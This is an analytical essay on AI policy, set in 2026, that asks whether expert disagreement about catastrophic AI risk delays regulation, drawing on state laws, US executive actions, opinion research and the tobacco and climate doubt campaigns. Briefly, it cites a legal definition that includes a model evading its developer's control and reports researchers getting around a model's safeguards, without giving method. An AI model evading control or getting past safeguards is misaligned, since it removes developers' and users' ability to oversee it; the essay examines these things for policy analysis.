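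SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the AI carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's or user's control. This threshold is far below human extinction. The LEAP panel's median expert thought AI would more likely than not cause a disaster of at least roughly this size by 2050, although LEAP's question covered any kind of incident. Legislators could therefore justify the law without deciding whether AI endangers 10% of humanity, the scale in LEAP's other question.

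California's SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. The state can fine a developer for breaking its own published framework, but the developer decides what to put in it.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing on amendments with the legislature that brought it close to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident and will face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The amendments removed a ban, included in the version the legislature passed in June 2025, on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

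In December 2025 the White House executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Congress had not passed any of the bills that would do so.

### The US executive

Federal policy was stricter at first. In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act to require companies to report on the training and safety testing of their largest models. President Trump rescinded that order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. No comparable survey had by then shown a sharp change in experts' views.

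In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. On 2 June, Trump signed an order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which told agencies to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners. The order says that nothing in the section containing these provisions authorises mandatory licensing.

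The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified weaknesses in this approach. Major developers could decline to take part, officials could define covered models too narrowly, or the review could be too short to find the risks. It also described a continuing shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as giving systems human values, to AI security, such as protection against cyberattacks. The order does not address loss of control.

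Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national. Mythos 5 was the more capable cybersecurity system, and Fable 5 was a version for the general public with safeguards against misuse. The department used export controls, under which sharing a controlled technology with a foreigner can count as an export even inside the United States, so the order also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order did not require a general shutdown, but Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to be sure of complying, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*. This was the first known US use of export controls of this kind, according to a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*.

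Anthropic disputed the evidence behind the order. Researchers, reportedly at Amazon, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no details of its concern, and that the demonstration the company had reviewed found only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new frontier releases, but it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law.

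The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reported that the department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Some outlets attributed the reversal to industry criticism and fear of foreign competition, but The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026) noted that the government had not given this explanation.

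These events led the policy analyst Adam Conner (2026) to conclude that the United States now has a "de facto" licensing system for frontier models. He made the argument in a Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions*, and more fully in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner argues that the administration, like a licensing authority, decides what standard frontier models must meet and when companies may sell them, and that it also controls who gets early access. On this view, no single step amounts to licensing, but after 12 June every developer knew what could happen if the government objected to a release. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

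The GPT-5.6 case is good evidence for Conner's view, because OpenAI said publicly that it had planned an open launch and changed the plan when the government asked. The Anthropic case fits less well, because Anthropic had worked with the government to test Fable 5's safeguards for weeks before launch, and the order could not have been a penalty for refusing to join a voluntary framework that did not yet exist. A normal licensing system also has a legal basis and published criteria. An analysis on the legal site Just Security argued that courts would quickly stop a mandatory permit scheme without plausible backing in statute. The administration has something closer to an unwritten power to interrupt a release, and a company cannot know in advance what would satisfy the government.

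The public also has little information about the administration's voluntary framework for testing AI models. The administration finished the framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In the autumn it declined to give key documents to a non-profit that had sued for them, despite an agreement to hand them over, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre, which is supposed to be independent, were informally answering to a White House office.

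### International declarations

In November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in Britain that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They agreed to cooperate on research but took on no legal duties. In September 2024, the Council of Europe opened a binding AI treaty for signature, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law rather than catastrophic risks.

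On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web reported that month that the text has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later, in a speech reported by Al Jazeera, UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a non-binding request for countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year.

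The number of governments that sign a summit declaration is a poor guide to how seriously they take the danger from AI, because a state may refuse to sign over the wording, the host or international oversight in general. Fewer governments signed in Paris than at Bletchley, even though AI had become far more capable in between, but the two texts also differed.

### Where "paralysis" is the right word

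The US Congress comes closest to paralysis. Forty-two months after the extinction statement, it had adopted no binding rule on catastrophic AI risk, and its Take It Down Act covers only intimate images published without consent. Several safety bills were pending, so this could change.

The EU published duties that cover catastrophic risk about 13 months after the statement and made them enforceable 38 months after it, so "paralysis" is the wrong word for its response. The gap between publication and enforcement was a transition planned when the EU adopted the law, not the result of a later failure to agree. The EU did delay its high-risk rules, but those address everyday harms.

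California took 31 months to bring a law, SB 53, into force. The bill took about nine months from introduction to signature, which leaves at most 22 months of delay in the sense used here. A year of that delay fell between the veto of SB 1047 and the signing of SB 53. New York will have taken 43 months, although its governor signed the law a year before it takes effect. Both states were slow but did pass laws. China regulated quickly, but it was addressing a different problem.

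The US executive is the hardest to classify. It replaced a binding reporting duty with a voluntary scheme, which looks like a retreat from regulation, but then forced a company to withdraw its best models on evidence that the company disputed. In that case, officials acted without waiting for experts to agree. However, the order applied to only one company and lapsed after 18 days, and the next administration could abandon the whole arrangement as easily as Trump abandoned Biden's.

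Legislators in Brussels, Sacramento and Washington had access to the same forecasts. California is especially useful to compare with Congress because both deal with the same companies and hear many of the same experts. Disagreement among those experts cannot by itself explain why California passed a law on catastrophic risk and Congress did not. It could still contribute alongside other causes, for example if legislators in Washington see the experts as more divided than California's legislators do.

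Disagreement may also have weakened the laws that passed. California and New York require developers to describe their precautions and report incidents, but neither state requires them to prove that a model is safe before releasing it. Legislators who are unsure how serious a danger is may find disclosure easier to support than a ban. The dates when laws took effect cannot show whether disagreement weakened them.

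## The view that expert disagreement holds lawmakers back

People who blame expert disagreement for slow AI regulation can accept that California and the European Union passed laws despite it. They can argue that disagreement makes a law less likely, especially where laws are already hard to pass, as in the US Congress. The argument has four premises: lawmakers depend on experts to judge technical risks, visible disagreement leaves them without guidance and makes voting for regulation riskier, a bill can fail at many stages, and companies keep developing AI while lawmakers hesitate.

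### Why disagreement might stop a bill

Few legislators can judge whether people might lose control of an advanced AI system, so they have to ask experts. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, argues that policymakers should place a high value on scientific consensus, but that AI scientists have no established way of reaching one. Climate scientists have the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a UN body whose authors meet repeatedly to work towards an agreed text. If they can't agree, they describe the remaining uncertainty in standard terms tied to a scale of probabilities. The nearest equivalent for AI, an international report led by Yoshua Bengio, mainly summarises evidence. Bommasani wanted NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, to take charge of forming a consensus. The UN has since created a scientific panel on AI. Bommasani also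 concedes that governments have set important policies without consulting scientists, so lawmakers don't always depend on experts.

Disagreement also makes voting for regulation politically riskier. A legislator who supports a rule that nearly all experts recommend can point to their advice if the rule turns out to be costly and unnecessary. If experts are divided, the legislator has less protection from blame, and opponents can quote eminent scientists against the rule. Doing nothing is usually safer for a legislator's career, because voters rarely blame one member of Congress when a law doesn't pass.

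Doubt about the experts matters more when a bill has to pass many stages. In Congress, a bill normally needs the support of a committee and then a majority in each chamber, and most bills also need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. The president can then veto it. Suppose a bill must clear five stages and has an 80% chance at each, regardless of what happens at the others. Its overall chance is about 33%. If doubt cuts the chance at each stage to 70%, the overall chance falls to about 17%, roughly half what it was. Real stages are not independent, because the same party leaders and arguments affect all of them, so the true effect could be much smaller.

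When a bill fails, the existing rules stay in place, and for AI those rules mostly allow development to continue. By contrast, a US company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, so disagreement about a drug's safety tends to keep it off the market. AI developers generally need no such approval, despite the Commerce Department's intervention in June 2026, so disagreement about AI tends to delay regulation instead. Indecision doesn't always favour the companies, though, because a bill to override California's and New York's laws has to pass the same stages in Congress as a bill to regulate AI.

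Field warns that scepticism about AI safety could be catastrophic, just as "skepticism toward climate science has caused delays in policy responses." Field adds that undue alarm could also do harm and lead people to miss opportunities. But scepticism is far more common among AI experts than among climate scientists. In Field's own survey, 42% of AI specialists agreed that AI better than the best human scientists is too far away to be worth worrying about. Voters who think AI experts are divided are right, unlike voters who think the same of climate scientists, so if that belief holds back AI regulation, better public information will not solve the problem.

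Some people who want strict rules think lawmakers should treat expert disagreement as a reason to act. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue this in *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say that disagreement about how a technology works is a sign of an immature field. Immaturity is usually reassuring, because physicists who were still arguing about the basic properties of matter could not have built a nuclear bomb. But AI companies can make increasingly capable systems without understanding how they work. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that disagreement does not prove the danger is real. Their argument is also about how lawmakers should respond, and in practice lawmakers may still find disagreement reassuring.

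### Evidence from climate change

Most of the evidence that perceived disagreement reduces support for rules comes from research on climate change. In June 2010, Ding and colleagues surveyed 751 US adults from a research company's randomly recruited panel. Only about a third said that most scientists think global warming is happening, while 5% said most scientists think it isn't, 45% said there was a lot of disagreement, and 16% did not know enough to say.

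Ding and colleagues also measured support for six climate policies, including a higher petrol tax and a requirement for electricity companies to use more renewable energy, on a scale from 1 to 4. People who recognised the scientific agreement were more certain that warming was happening and more likely to believe that it was harmful, caused by humans and solvable. People with these beliefs supported the policies more. Recognising the agreement was associated, through these beliefs, with an extra 0.21 points of policy support, or about 0.3 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary). Certainty that warming was happening accounted for about half of this association.

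This kind of survey cannot establish what caused what. People who already wanted climate action may have been readier to believe that scientists agreed. Ding and colleagues tested two models in which the influence ran in other directions and found no support for either, but they acknowledged that only an experiment could prove the cause. They also grouped people who did not know what scientists thought with those who thought scientists disagreed, so the result may partly reflect a lack of interest in the subject. McCright and colleagues (2013) largely confirmed the findings with national data from March 2012, and found that political orientation also influenced both perceived agreement and support for government action.

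Psychologists have developed this idea into the *gateway belief model*. As Rode and colleagues (2021) describe it, most people never examine the evidence on climate change directly, so they judge its strength by how much scientists agree. People who come to see more agreement become more convinced and more worried, and their worry makes them more likely to support public action. If the model is right, news of disagreement should have the opposite effect at each step.

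Aklin and Urpelainen's experiment fits that prediction. A small sceptical minority of scientists reduced public support, regardless of respondents' social and economic backgrounds. They concluded that a stronger consensus will not generate public support unless sceptics become almost silent. If the same is true of AI, moderately reducing expert disagreement would do little to speed up regulation, because many sceptics would remain.

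But the experiment does not isolate the effect of disagreement. Adding sceptics to a group of worried experts makes the group more divided, but also less worried on average. Suppose ten experts each put the chance of a catastrophe at 10%, and five of them then change their estimate to zero. The experts now disagree, and their mean estimate has fallen from 10% to 5%. Legislators who become less keen on a rule may be responding, sensibly, to the lower mean. To measure the effect of disagreement alone, researchers would need to compare this divided group with ten experts who all say 5%.

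*“Counting votes” in public responses to scientific disputes* varied the balance of opinion more finely. In its experiment, 2,600 Americans each read a mock article about one of eight scientific disputes, on subjects such as dietary salt and dark matter. The share of scientists on one side took 13 values between 100% and zero. This share somewhat affected how much agreement readers thought there was, but had less effect on their attitudes to the topic. People can evidently notice that experts are divided without changing their own views much.

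*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* found a similar pattern when researchers tried to correct people's beliefs about scientists' views. About a third of the participants read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. Another third read both that message and a second one saying that 88% of climate scientists consider climate change a crisis. A control group read neither. The table compares people who read only the 97% message with the control group.

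| Outcome | Effect, in standard deviations | Readers of the message who scored above the control group's average |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived scientific agreement | 0.47 | 68% |
| Belief that humans cause climate change | 0.10 | 54% |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.06 | 52% |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 | 52% |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 51% |

The last column converts each effect into a percentage, assuming that answers follow a bell curve; 50% means no effect. The message substantially changed what people thought about scientists, but hardly changed what they wanted governments to do. The effect on support for public action had a 95% confidence interval of −0.03 to 0.08, so a small increase is possible but a large one is unlikely. Adding the 88% figure did not increase support either.

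Earlier research found similar results. The paper on the 27-country test cites two meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many others), which found that messages about scientific consensus changed people's own beliefs and worry by only about 0.1 standard deviations. One of them, which also covered other kinds of climate message, found no effect on support for public action. Some individual studies, mostly in the United States, did find increased support.

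The 27-country test was also a fairly weak attempt to change minds. Participants already estimated the scientific consensus at 85% on average, so the message could correct an error of only 12 percentage points. They read the message once, most had probably heard about the subject for years, and 68% had university degrees. Repeating the message to people with larger misperceptions might do more. The test is still evidence against the idea that lawmakers would soon face strong public pressure if people learned that experts agreed.

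### The missing experiment on AI

No published experiment appears to have varied how much experts agree about AI risk and then measured support for regulation. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) used a similar method in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, testing messages about AI on 1,063 people. They conclude that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, and that concern rises when messages describe nearer harms, such as damage to jobs, relationships and mental health. They say extinction warnings are weak partly because people are reluctant to think about death and struggle to grasp exponential growth. If they are right, these warnings would leave many people unmoved even if every expert endorsed them.

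*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans to examine whether perceived risk from AI and trust in the technology, AI companies and the government predict support for slowing AI development and banning some advanced systems. The study doesn't include perceived expert agreement as a predictor, so it can't show whether people who think experts are divided are less likely to support these policies.

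The climate results may exaggerate how much disagreement affects support for AI rules. People may expect scientists to agree about whether the planet is warming, which instruments can measure, but not about machines that nobody has built yet. If so, news of a dispute over AI would surprise them less. But many people have thought about AI for only a few years, and their opinions may be easier to change. Researchers would have to run the experiment on AI to find out which effect is larger.

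### What Americans want

Americans are worried about AI and want the government to act, even though the dispute among experts is well publicised. This suggests that expert disagreement does not strongly dampen public demand for restraining AI. In a September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that the 64% included 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

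People's answers to polls depend on the wording, so Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that used different questions and random samples. All five found more negative than positive views of AI. In the Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey, 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, and 9% were more excited than concerned. When Pew first asked in 2021, concerned people outnumbered excited ones by only about two to one. Public concern therefore grew while experts continued to disagree widely.

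Many Americans also worry about the extreme outcomes that experts dispute. Roser cites a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll in which 38% of respondents were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI could threaten human survival. The question was about concern rather than probability, so respondents who thought extinction very unlikely could still have said they were concerned. In an earlier survey by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, 59% of American respondents agreed with the May 2023 statement on extinction risk, according to its *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*. Among those who disagreed, 23% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and 9% thought people would keep AI under control.

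Americans do not seem to take their level of concern from experts. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) found that registered voters thought large-scale harms from AI significantly more likely than AI experts did. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which reviews earlier surveys, reports that both groups nevertheless favoured regulation.

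People do appear to want scientists involved in decisions about AI. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed Americans about who should decide how AI develops. International scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations ranked highest, ahead of the companies that build AI. Nearly three-quarters of adults wanted slow, heavily regulated development. A campaign group's survey deserves some caution, but the result on regulation is consistent with the AP-NORC poll.

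These polls do not rule out an effect of disagreement on the public, because demand for regulation might be even higher if experts agreed. The polls also do not show how many respondents knew that experts were divided. Some may have assumed that most experts were worried, much as Aklin and Urpelainen's respondents assumed near-unanimity unless told otherwise. If so, demand could fall as people learned more about the dispute.

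Opinion also differs by party. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. Expert disagreement might matter most to Republican voters and legislators, who could cite sceptical experts to support what they already believed. But the parties might equally have differed without any expert dispute, for example because President Trump opposed restrictions.

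Public concern puts pressure on Congress only if it affects how people vote. When Ding and colleagues wrote in 2011, most Americans thought that the president and Congress should address global warming, but only a minority considered it a high priority. Concern about AI may be similarly widespread but low in priority. Labow also reports that 39% of adults trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, while 23% preferred the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. With such a small gap, neither party could be confident that acting on AI would win votes.

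Even so, the polls weaken one version of the argument, in which expert disagreement makes the public doubtful and public doubt makes lawmakers hesitate. Millner and Ollivier (2015) suggest that politicians are unlikely to be able to support environmental policies that conflict with what most people believe. They note that the share of Americans who thought the climate was warming fell from 78% in July 2006 to 57% in October 2009, without a matching change in scientific understanding. A politician who wanted climate legislation in 2009 had reason to worry about losing voters. On AI, by contrast, most voters in 2026 already wanted more caution.

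If expert disagreement held Congress back, it probably did so by making legislators unsure, or by giving opponents of regulation, including any companies that deliberately spread doubt, respectable experts to quote. Surveys of the public cannot test either possibility. Legislators have staff to research a dispute and can question the experts in person, so they may be harder to confuse than the average voter. They also have more reason to use a dispute as an excuse for not acting. An experiment that gave legislators or their staff different accounts of expert opinion on AI could test whether hearing about disagreement makes them less willing to support a bill.

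## How tobacco and fossil fuel companies used doubt to delay rules

Manufactured doubt is uncertainty that an interested party deliberately creates or exaggerates to avoid rules or lawsuits. US tobacco companies began producing it in 1953 to protect cigarettes, and a coalition of power, coal, oil and manufacturing companies did the same over climate change from 1989. In both cases independent scientists increasingly agreed, so the companies had to make experts look more divided than they were. Internal documents, many released through lawsuits, leave little question about what the companies intended. It is much harder to tell how long they delayed rules.

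### Tobacco

Two surgeons linked smoking to lung cancer in 1939, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. Stronger evidence came in 1950, when an American and a British study both found that lung cancer patients were much more likely than other patients to have smoked heavily. A *Reader's Digest* article, "Cancer by the Carton", brought the news to a mass audience in December 1952. In 1953, doctors reported that mice painted with cigarette tar developed malignant tumours.

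In December 1953, the heads of the leading US tobacco companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. They had hired the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton, and they agreed to use science to fight the scientific evidence against smoking. In 1954 they set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, led by the prominent geneticist C. C. Little, with the stated purpose of studying tobacco's health effects. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) describes the committee as a propaganda machine that mainly looked for, funded and promoted research contradicting the evidence against smoking. In its first year, the committee sent a pamphlet on the "cigarette controversy" to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers.

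In July 1963 Addison Yeaman, the chief lawyer of the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, wrote a memo assessing the damage a forthcoming government report might do. The memo indicates that top executives already knew smoking was dangerous, according to PBS's *Addison Yeaman Memo*. In the report, published in January 1964, the Surgeon General's advisory committee concluded that cigarettes cause lung cancer in men.

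Congress passed a law 18 months later that required every cigarette packet, from January 1966, to carry the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health". The law also barred states from requiring any other health warning on packets. In 1970, Congress banned cigarette advertising on radio and television from January 1971.

The companies disputed the science throughout. A 1969 Brown & Williamson advertising proposal stated, "Doubt is our product", reasoning that doubt was the best way to compete with the facts in the public's mind and would establish a controversy (SourceWatch, *Smoking and Health Proposal*). In 1972, Fred Panzer of the industry's trade association told its president that the companies had followed a "holding strategy" for nearly twenty years. According to his memo, quoted by SourceWatch, they had created doubt about the health charge "without actually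 denying it".

A second dispute then began over second-hand smoke. In 1981 a Japanese study linked it to lung cancer, and in 1986 the US Surgeon General and the National Academy of Sciences both concluded that it causes disease. Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* describes how the companies returned to the methods they had used in the 1950s. In 1988 three of them founded a new research body, the Center for Indoor Air Research.

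The industry's research bodies closed under a 1998 settlement between the companies and 46 states. In 1999 the federal government sued the companies under a racketeering law written with organised crime in mind. *A Judge Accepts a Claim Paralleling the Mafia and the Tobacco Industry* (Sebok, 2006) reports that Judge Gladys Kessler ruled for the government on 17 August 2006. She found that the companies had broken the racketeering law and would probably do so again. Higher courts upheld part of her decision, and the Supreme Court declined to hear further appeals in June 2010, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, et al*. Congress passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act in 2009, 59 years after the studies of 1950. The act gave the Food and Drug Administration broad power to regulate tobacco products.

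### Climate change

Exxon's scientists began warning its executives about global warming in 1977. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers to check how accurate the scientists' forecasts were. They found 16 temperature projections dated between 1977 and 2003. Company scientists built or ran the models behind 12 of these, often with outside researchers, and reported the other four from elsewhere.

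Supran and colleagues compared each projection with the temperatures that followed. They counted a projection as accurate if statistical uncertainty could explain the difference. A second test allowed for errors in forecasting emissions, since even a good climate model will give the wrong temperature if its user assumes the wrong amount of carbon dioxide. Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate, depending on the test. The average projected warming was 0.20°C per decade, about the same as in independent studies. The company's scientists also correctly expected human-caused warming to become detectable around 2000, give or take five years.

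Meanwhile, ExxonMobil publicly stressed uncertainty and disparaged climate models. Supran and Oreskes have given expert advice in some of the lawsuits against oil companies, which is a reason to check their work carefully, but anyone can compare old projections with the temperature record. The results show that the company had no better private forecasts to justify its public scepticism, though they don't show that executives in 1982 could be sure their scientists were right.

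The Global Climate Coalition led much of the early campaign in Washington. The National Association of Manufacturers founded it in June 1989 with 16 member organisations, and two years later it had 79. Electricity companies and the coal, steel and rail industries made up almost half its membership on average, while the American Petroleum Institute represented the big oil companies. *Advocating inaction* (Brulle, 2022) reconstructs the coalition's history from archives, tax records, interviews and testimony to Congress.

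By 1990 the coalition had settled on three arguments: the science was uncertain, cutting emissions would be expensive, and developing countries had to take part. It lobbied against binding limits in the 1992 UN climate treaty, and the final treaty contained none. It then lobbied for a voluntary US climate plan, which President Clinton adopted in 1993.

In December 1995, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) concluded that the evidence suggested a "discernible human influence" on the climate. That month, the coalition's own scientists told it that nearly all the sceptics' scientific arguments were false. It still joined critics who publicly accused Ben Santer, the lead author of the relevant IPCC chapter, of removing references to uncertainty for political reasons. The IPCC's chair defended Santer, and governments endorsed the report in July 1996. One IPCC official called the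 coalition's effort "totally ineffective". BP left the coalition that October.

The coalition then focused on costs and the Senate. In July 1997 senators voted 95–0 for the Byrd-Hagel resolution, which opposed any climate agreement that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the US economy. The coalition and several trade associations followed with a $13 million advertising campaign on the theme "It's not global and it won't work". The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding emissions limits for rich countries, but never asked the Senate to ratify it. President George W. Bush rejected it in March 2001. According to talking points for a White House meeting with the coalition that June, he did so partly because of its members' input. The coalition disbanded in January 2002.

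Doubt about the science remained useful to opponents of climate laws. According to Project Syndicate, the Republican consultant Frank Luntz advised clients in 2002 that voters believed scientists had reached no consensus, and that their views would change if they came to think the science was settled. Luntz may have overestimated this effect, since telling people about the consensus hardly changed their support for action in the 27-country experiment described earlier. But the politicians he advised may have acted on his theory even if it was wrong.

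In October 2003, the Senate voted 55 to 43 against a bill to cap US greenhouse gas emissions. The House passed a bill to cap them in June 2009, by 219 votes to 212, but Senate leaders gave up on it in July 2010 without a vote.

### The techniques

Companies can fund sound research that draws attention away from their product. The tobacco industry's committee supported Wilhelm Hueper, whose work convincingly linked asbestos to lung cancer and gave the industry another cause of the disease to talk about. Law firms acting for tobacco companies paid for studies of how genes, stress and low-protein diets affect health. The Center for Indoor Air Research spent $11.2 million on peer-reviewed projects between 1989 and 1993, and 70% of them examined indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke.

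A few dissenting scientists can make a field look divided if somebody promotes them well. Notes from a 1988 meeting of tobacco companies in London describe a plan to recruit teams of scientists in key countries to "keep the controversy alive". The day before the IPCC presented its 1992 assessment, the Global Climate Coalition held a press conference where two well-known sceptics said there was essentially no scientific evidence for global warming.

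Dissenters are more convincing when nobody knows who pays them. Tobacco companies commissioned a study to counter the 1981 Japanese research on second-hand smoke. Their lawyers managed the project, and an industry consultant published the results as sole author. The paper acknowledged tobacco company funding but did not reveal how closely the companies had been involved. One of the study's original Japanese investigators, who had kept the data, later showed that the published analysis had left out results that did not support the industry's argument. Bero and a colleague separately analysed 106 reviews of research on second-hand smoke. The only factor that distinguished the reviews that found it harmless was whether the author had ties to the tobacco industry; the quality of the review made no difference.

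A company can also demand more proof than science can supply. Researchers cannot deliberately give people a suspected poison, so some uncertainty always remains for a company to point to. *Science for Sale* (Michaels, 2020) describes how consultants call animal studies irrelevant, human data unrepresentative and exposure measurements unreliable. They may also obtain the raw data from a damaging study and change the assumptions until the results no longer show harm. Michaels, an epidemiologist who ran the federal workplace safety agency under President Obama, argues that companies prefer debating the science to debating the policy because it is easier and more effective.

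But some requests for better evidence are honest. Michaels accepts that industry consultants' conclusions can be right. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) assessed second-hand smoke, some of the tobacco companies' criticisms were valid, and the agency improved its report in response. When an industry expert asks for more research, legislators can't tell from the request alone whether it is a delaying tactic.

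News organisations can spread doubt without intending to. From 1949 to 1987, the US Fairness Doctrine required broadcasters to cover controversial subjects in a balanced way, which in practice meant giving different sides roughly equal time. Tobacco companies used the rule to get their own science on air. When most scientists agree, equal time makes the minority look much larger than it is. *Manufacturing doubt* (2009), a study of journalists covering a scientific controversy, found that their use of claims about uncertainty depended largely on how they saw their job and their audience.

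The climate campaign also argued that cutting emissions would be expensive, which could persuade even a senator who accepted everything the IPCC had written to vote against a treaty. In 1989 the Global Climate Coalition publicised a study that found cutting carbon emissions by 20% would raise electricity costs by 20% for industry and 15% for households. In 1998 it publicised another, which put the direct cost of the Kyoto Protocol at $2,700 for a family of four. Paul Bernstein, an economist who worked on several of the coalition's studies, later said that they had deliberately not fully examined the cost of failing to act.

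### How honest studies can mislead

A company can mislead policymakers without faking, or even funding, any research. Weatherall and colleagues used a computer model of scientists, policymakers and a propagandist to show how. The scientists want to know whether a new option, B, works better than a familiar one, A, which succeeds half the time. For tobacco, B might be giving up smoking. Suppose B succeeds 55% of the time, but the scientists know only that the rate is either 55% or 45%.

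In each round, scientists who think B is probably better test it and share their results with colleagues. Everyone then revises their beliefs using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence. Policymakers start out sceptical about B and run no tests, but they listen to some of the scientists. The propagandist sees every result and shows policymakers only those in which B did badly.

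Suppose 20 scientists each test B ten times a round, and each study's score is its successes minus its failures. In this model, a policymaker's belief depends only on their starting belief and the total score of the studies they hear about.

- An average study has 5.5 successes and 4.5 failures, for a score of +1.
- By chance, about 26% of studies have more failures than successes. These score about −3 on average.
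- The propagandist can therefore pass on about five misleading studies a round, with a total score of about −16.
- A policymaker who listens to ten of the scientists gets about +10 from them. The overall total is −6, so this policymaker becomes steadily more convinced of the wrong answer.

The evidence would favour the truth only if the policymaker listened to at least 16 of the 20 scientists. This calculation counts some bad results twice, because a policymaker may hear about the same study from both its author and the propagandist. Without the double counting, nine scientists would be enough. When Weatherall and colleagues removed the double counting from their simulations, they found a similar but weaker effect. In many of their simulations, the scientists became almost certain of the truth while the policymakers became almost certain of the opposite.

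Larger studies give the propagandist fewer misleading results to share. If each scientist tested B 100 times, about 13% of studies would wrongly favor A, and with 1,000 tests fewer than one in 1,000 would. Propaganda also fails more often when B is much better than A, because fewer studies go wrong by chance. Adding scientists doesn't necessarily help, because if policymakers still listen to the same number as before, the extra studies mainly give the propagandist more misleading results to choose from.

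Weatherall and colleagues also modelled a propagandist who pays for research and publishes only the favourable results. A propagandist who can afford 1,000 tests of B would do best to run each one as a separate study. About 450 would fail, and the propagandist could publish those and hide the rest, whereas a single study of all 1,000 tests would almost certainly show that B is better. But when many scientists are already running small studies, sharing their misleading results is cheaper and often works better than producing new ones.

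In another version, policymakers got all their information from a journalist who reported one result for each side in every round. They still moved towards the truth, but much more slowly than when the journalist reported everything, and often more slowly than when the journalist picked two results at random.

In the model, selective sharing can work, but this doesn't prove that it worked for tobacco companies. The model's policymakers never suspect that the propagandist is choosing what to show them, and they have no voters or donors to consider. Still, the model explains why real disagreement is useful to a company that opposes regulation. While scientists disagree, the company can quote honest researchers who happen to be on its side, and it can find more of them the longer the disagreement lasts.

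### When doubt is worth paying for

*Manufacturing Doubt* (Bramoullé and Orset, 2015) examines when a company would try to create doubt about scientific findings. In its model, a polluting industry can pay for reports that its activity is harmless, and citizens mistake these for independent science. The government then limits pollution according to what citizens believe, even if scientists know those beliefs are wrong.

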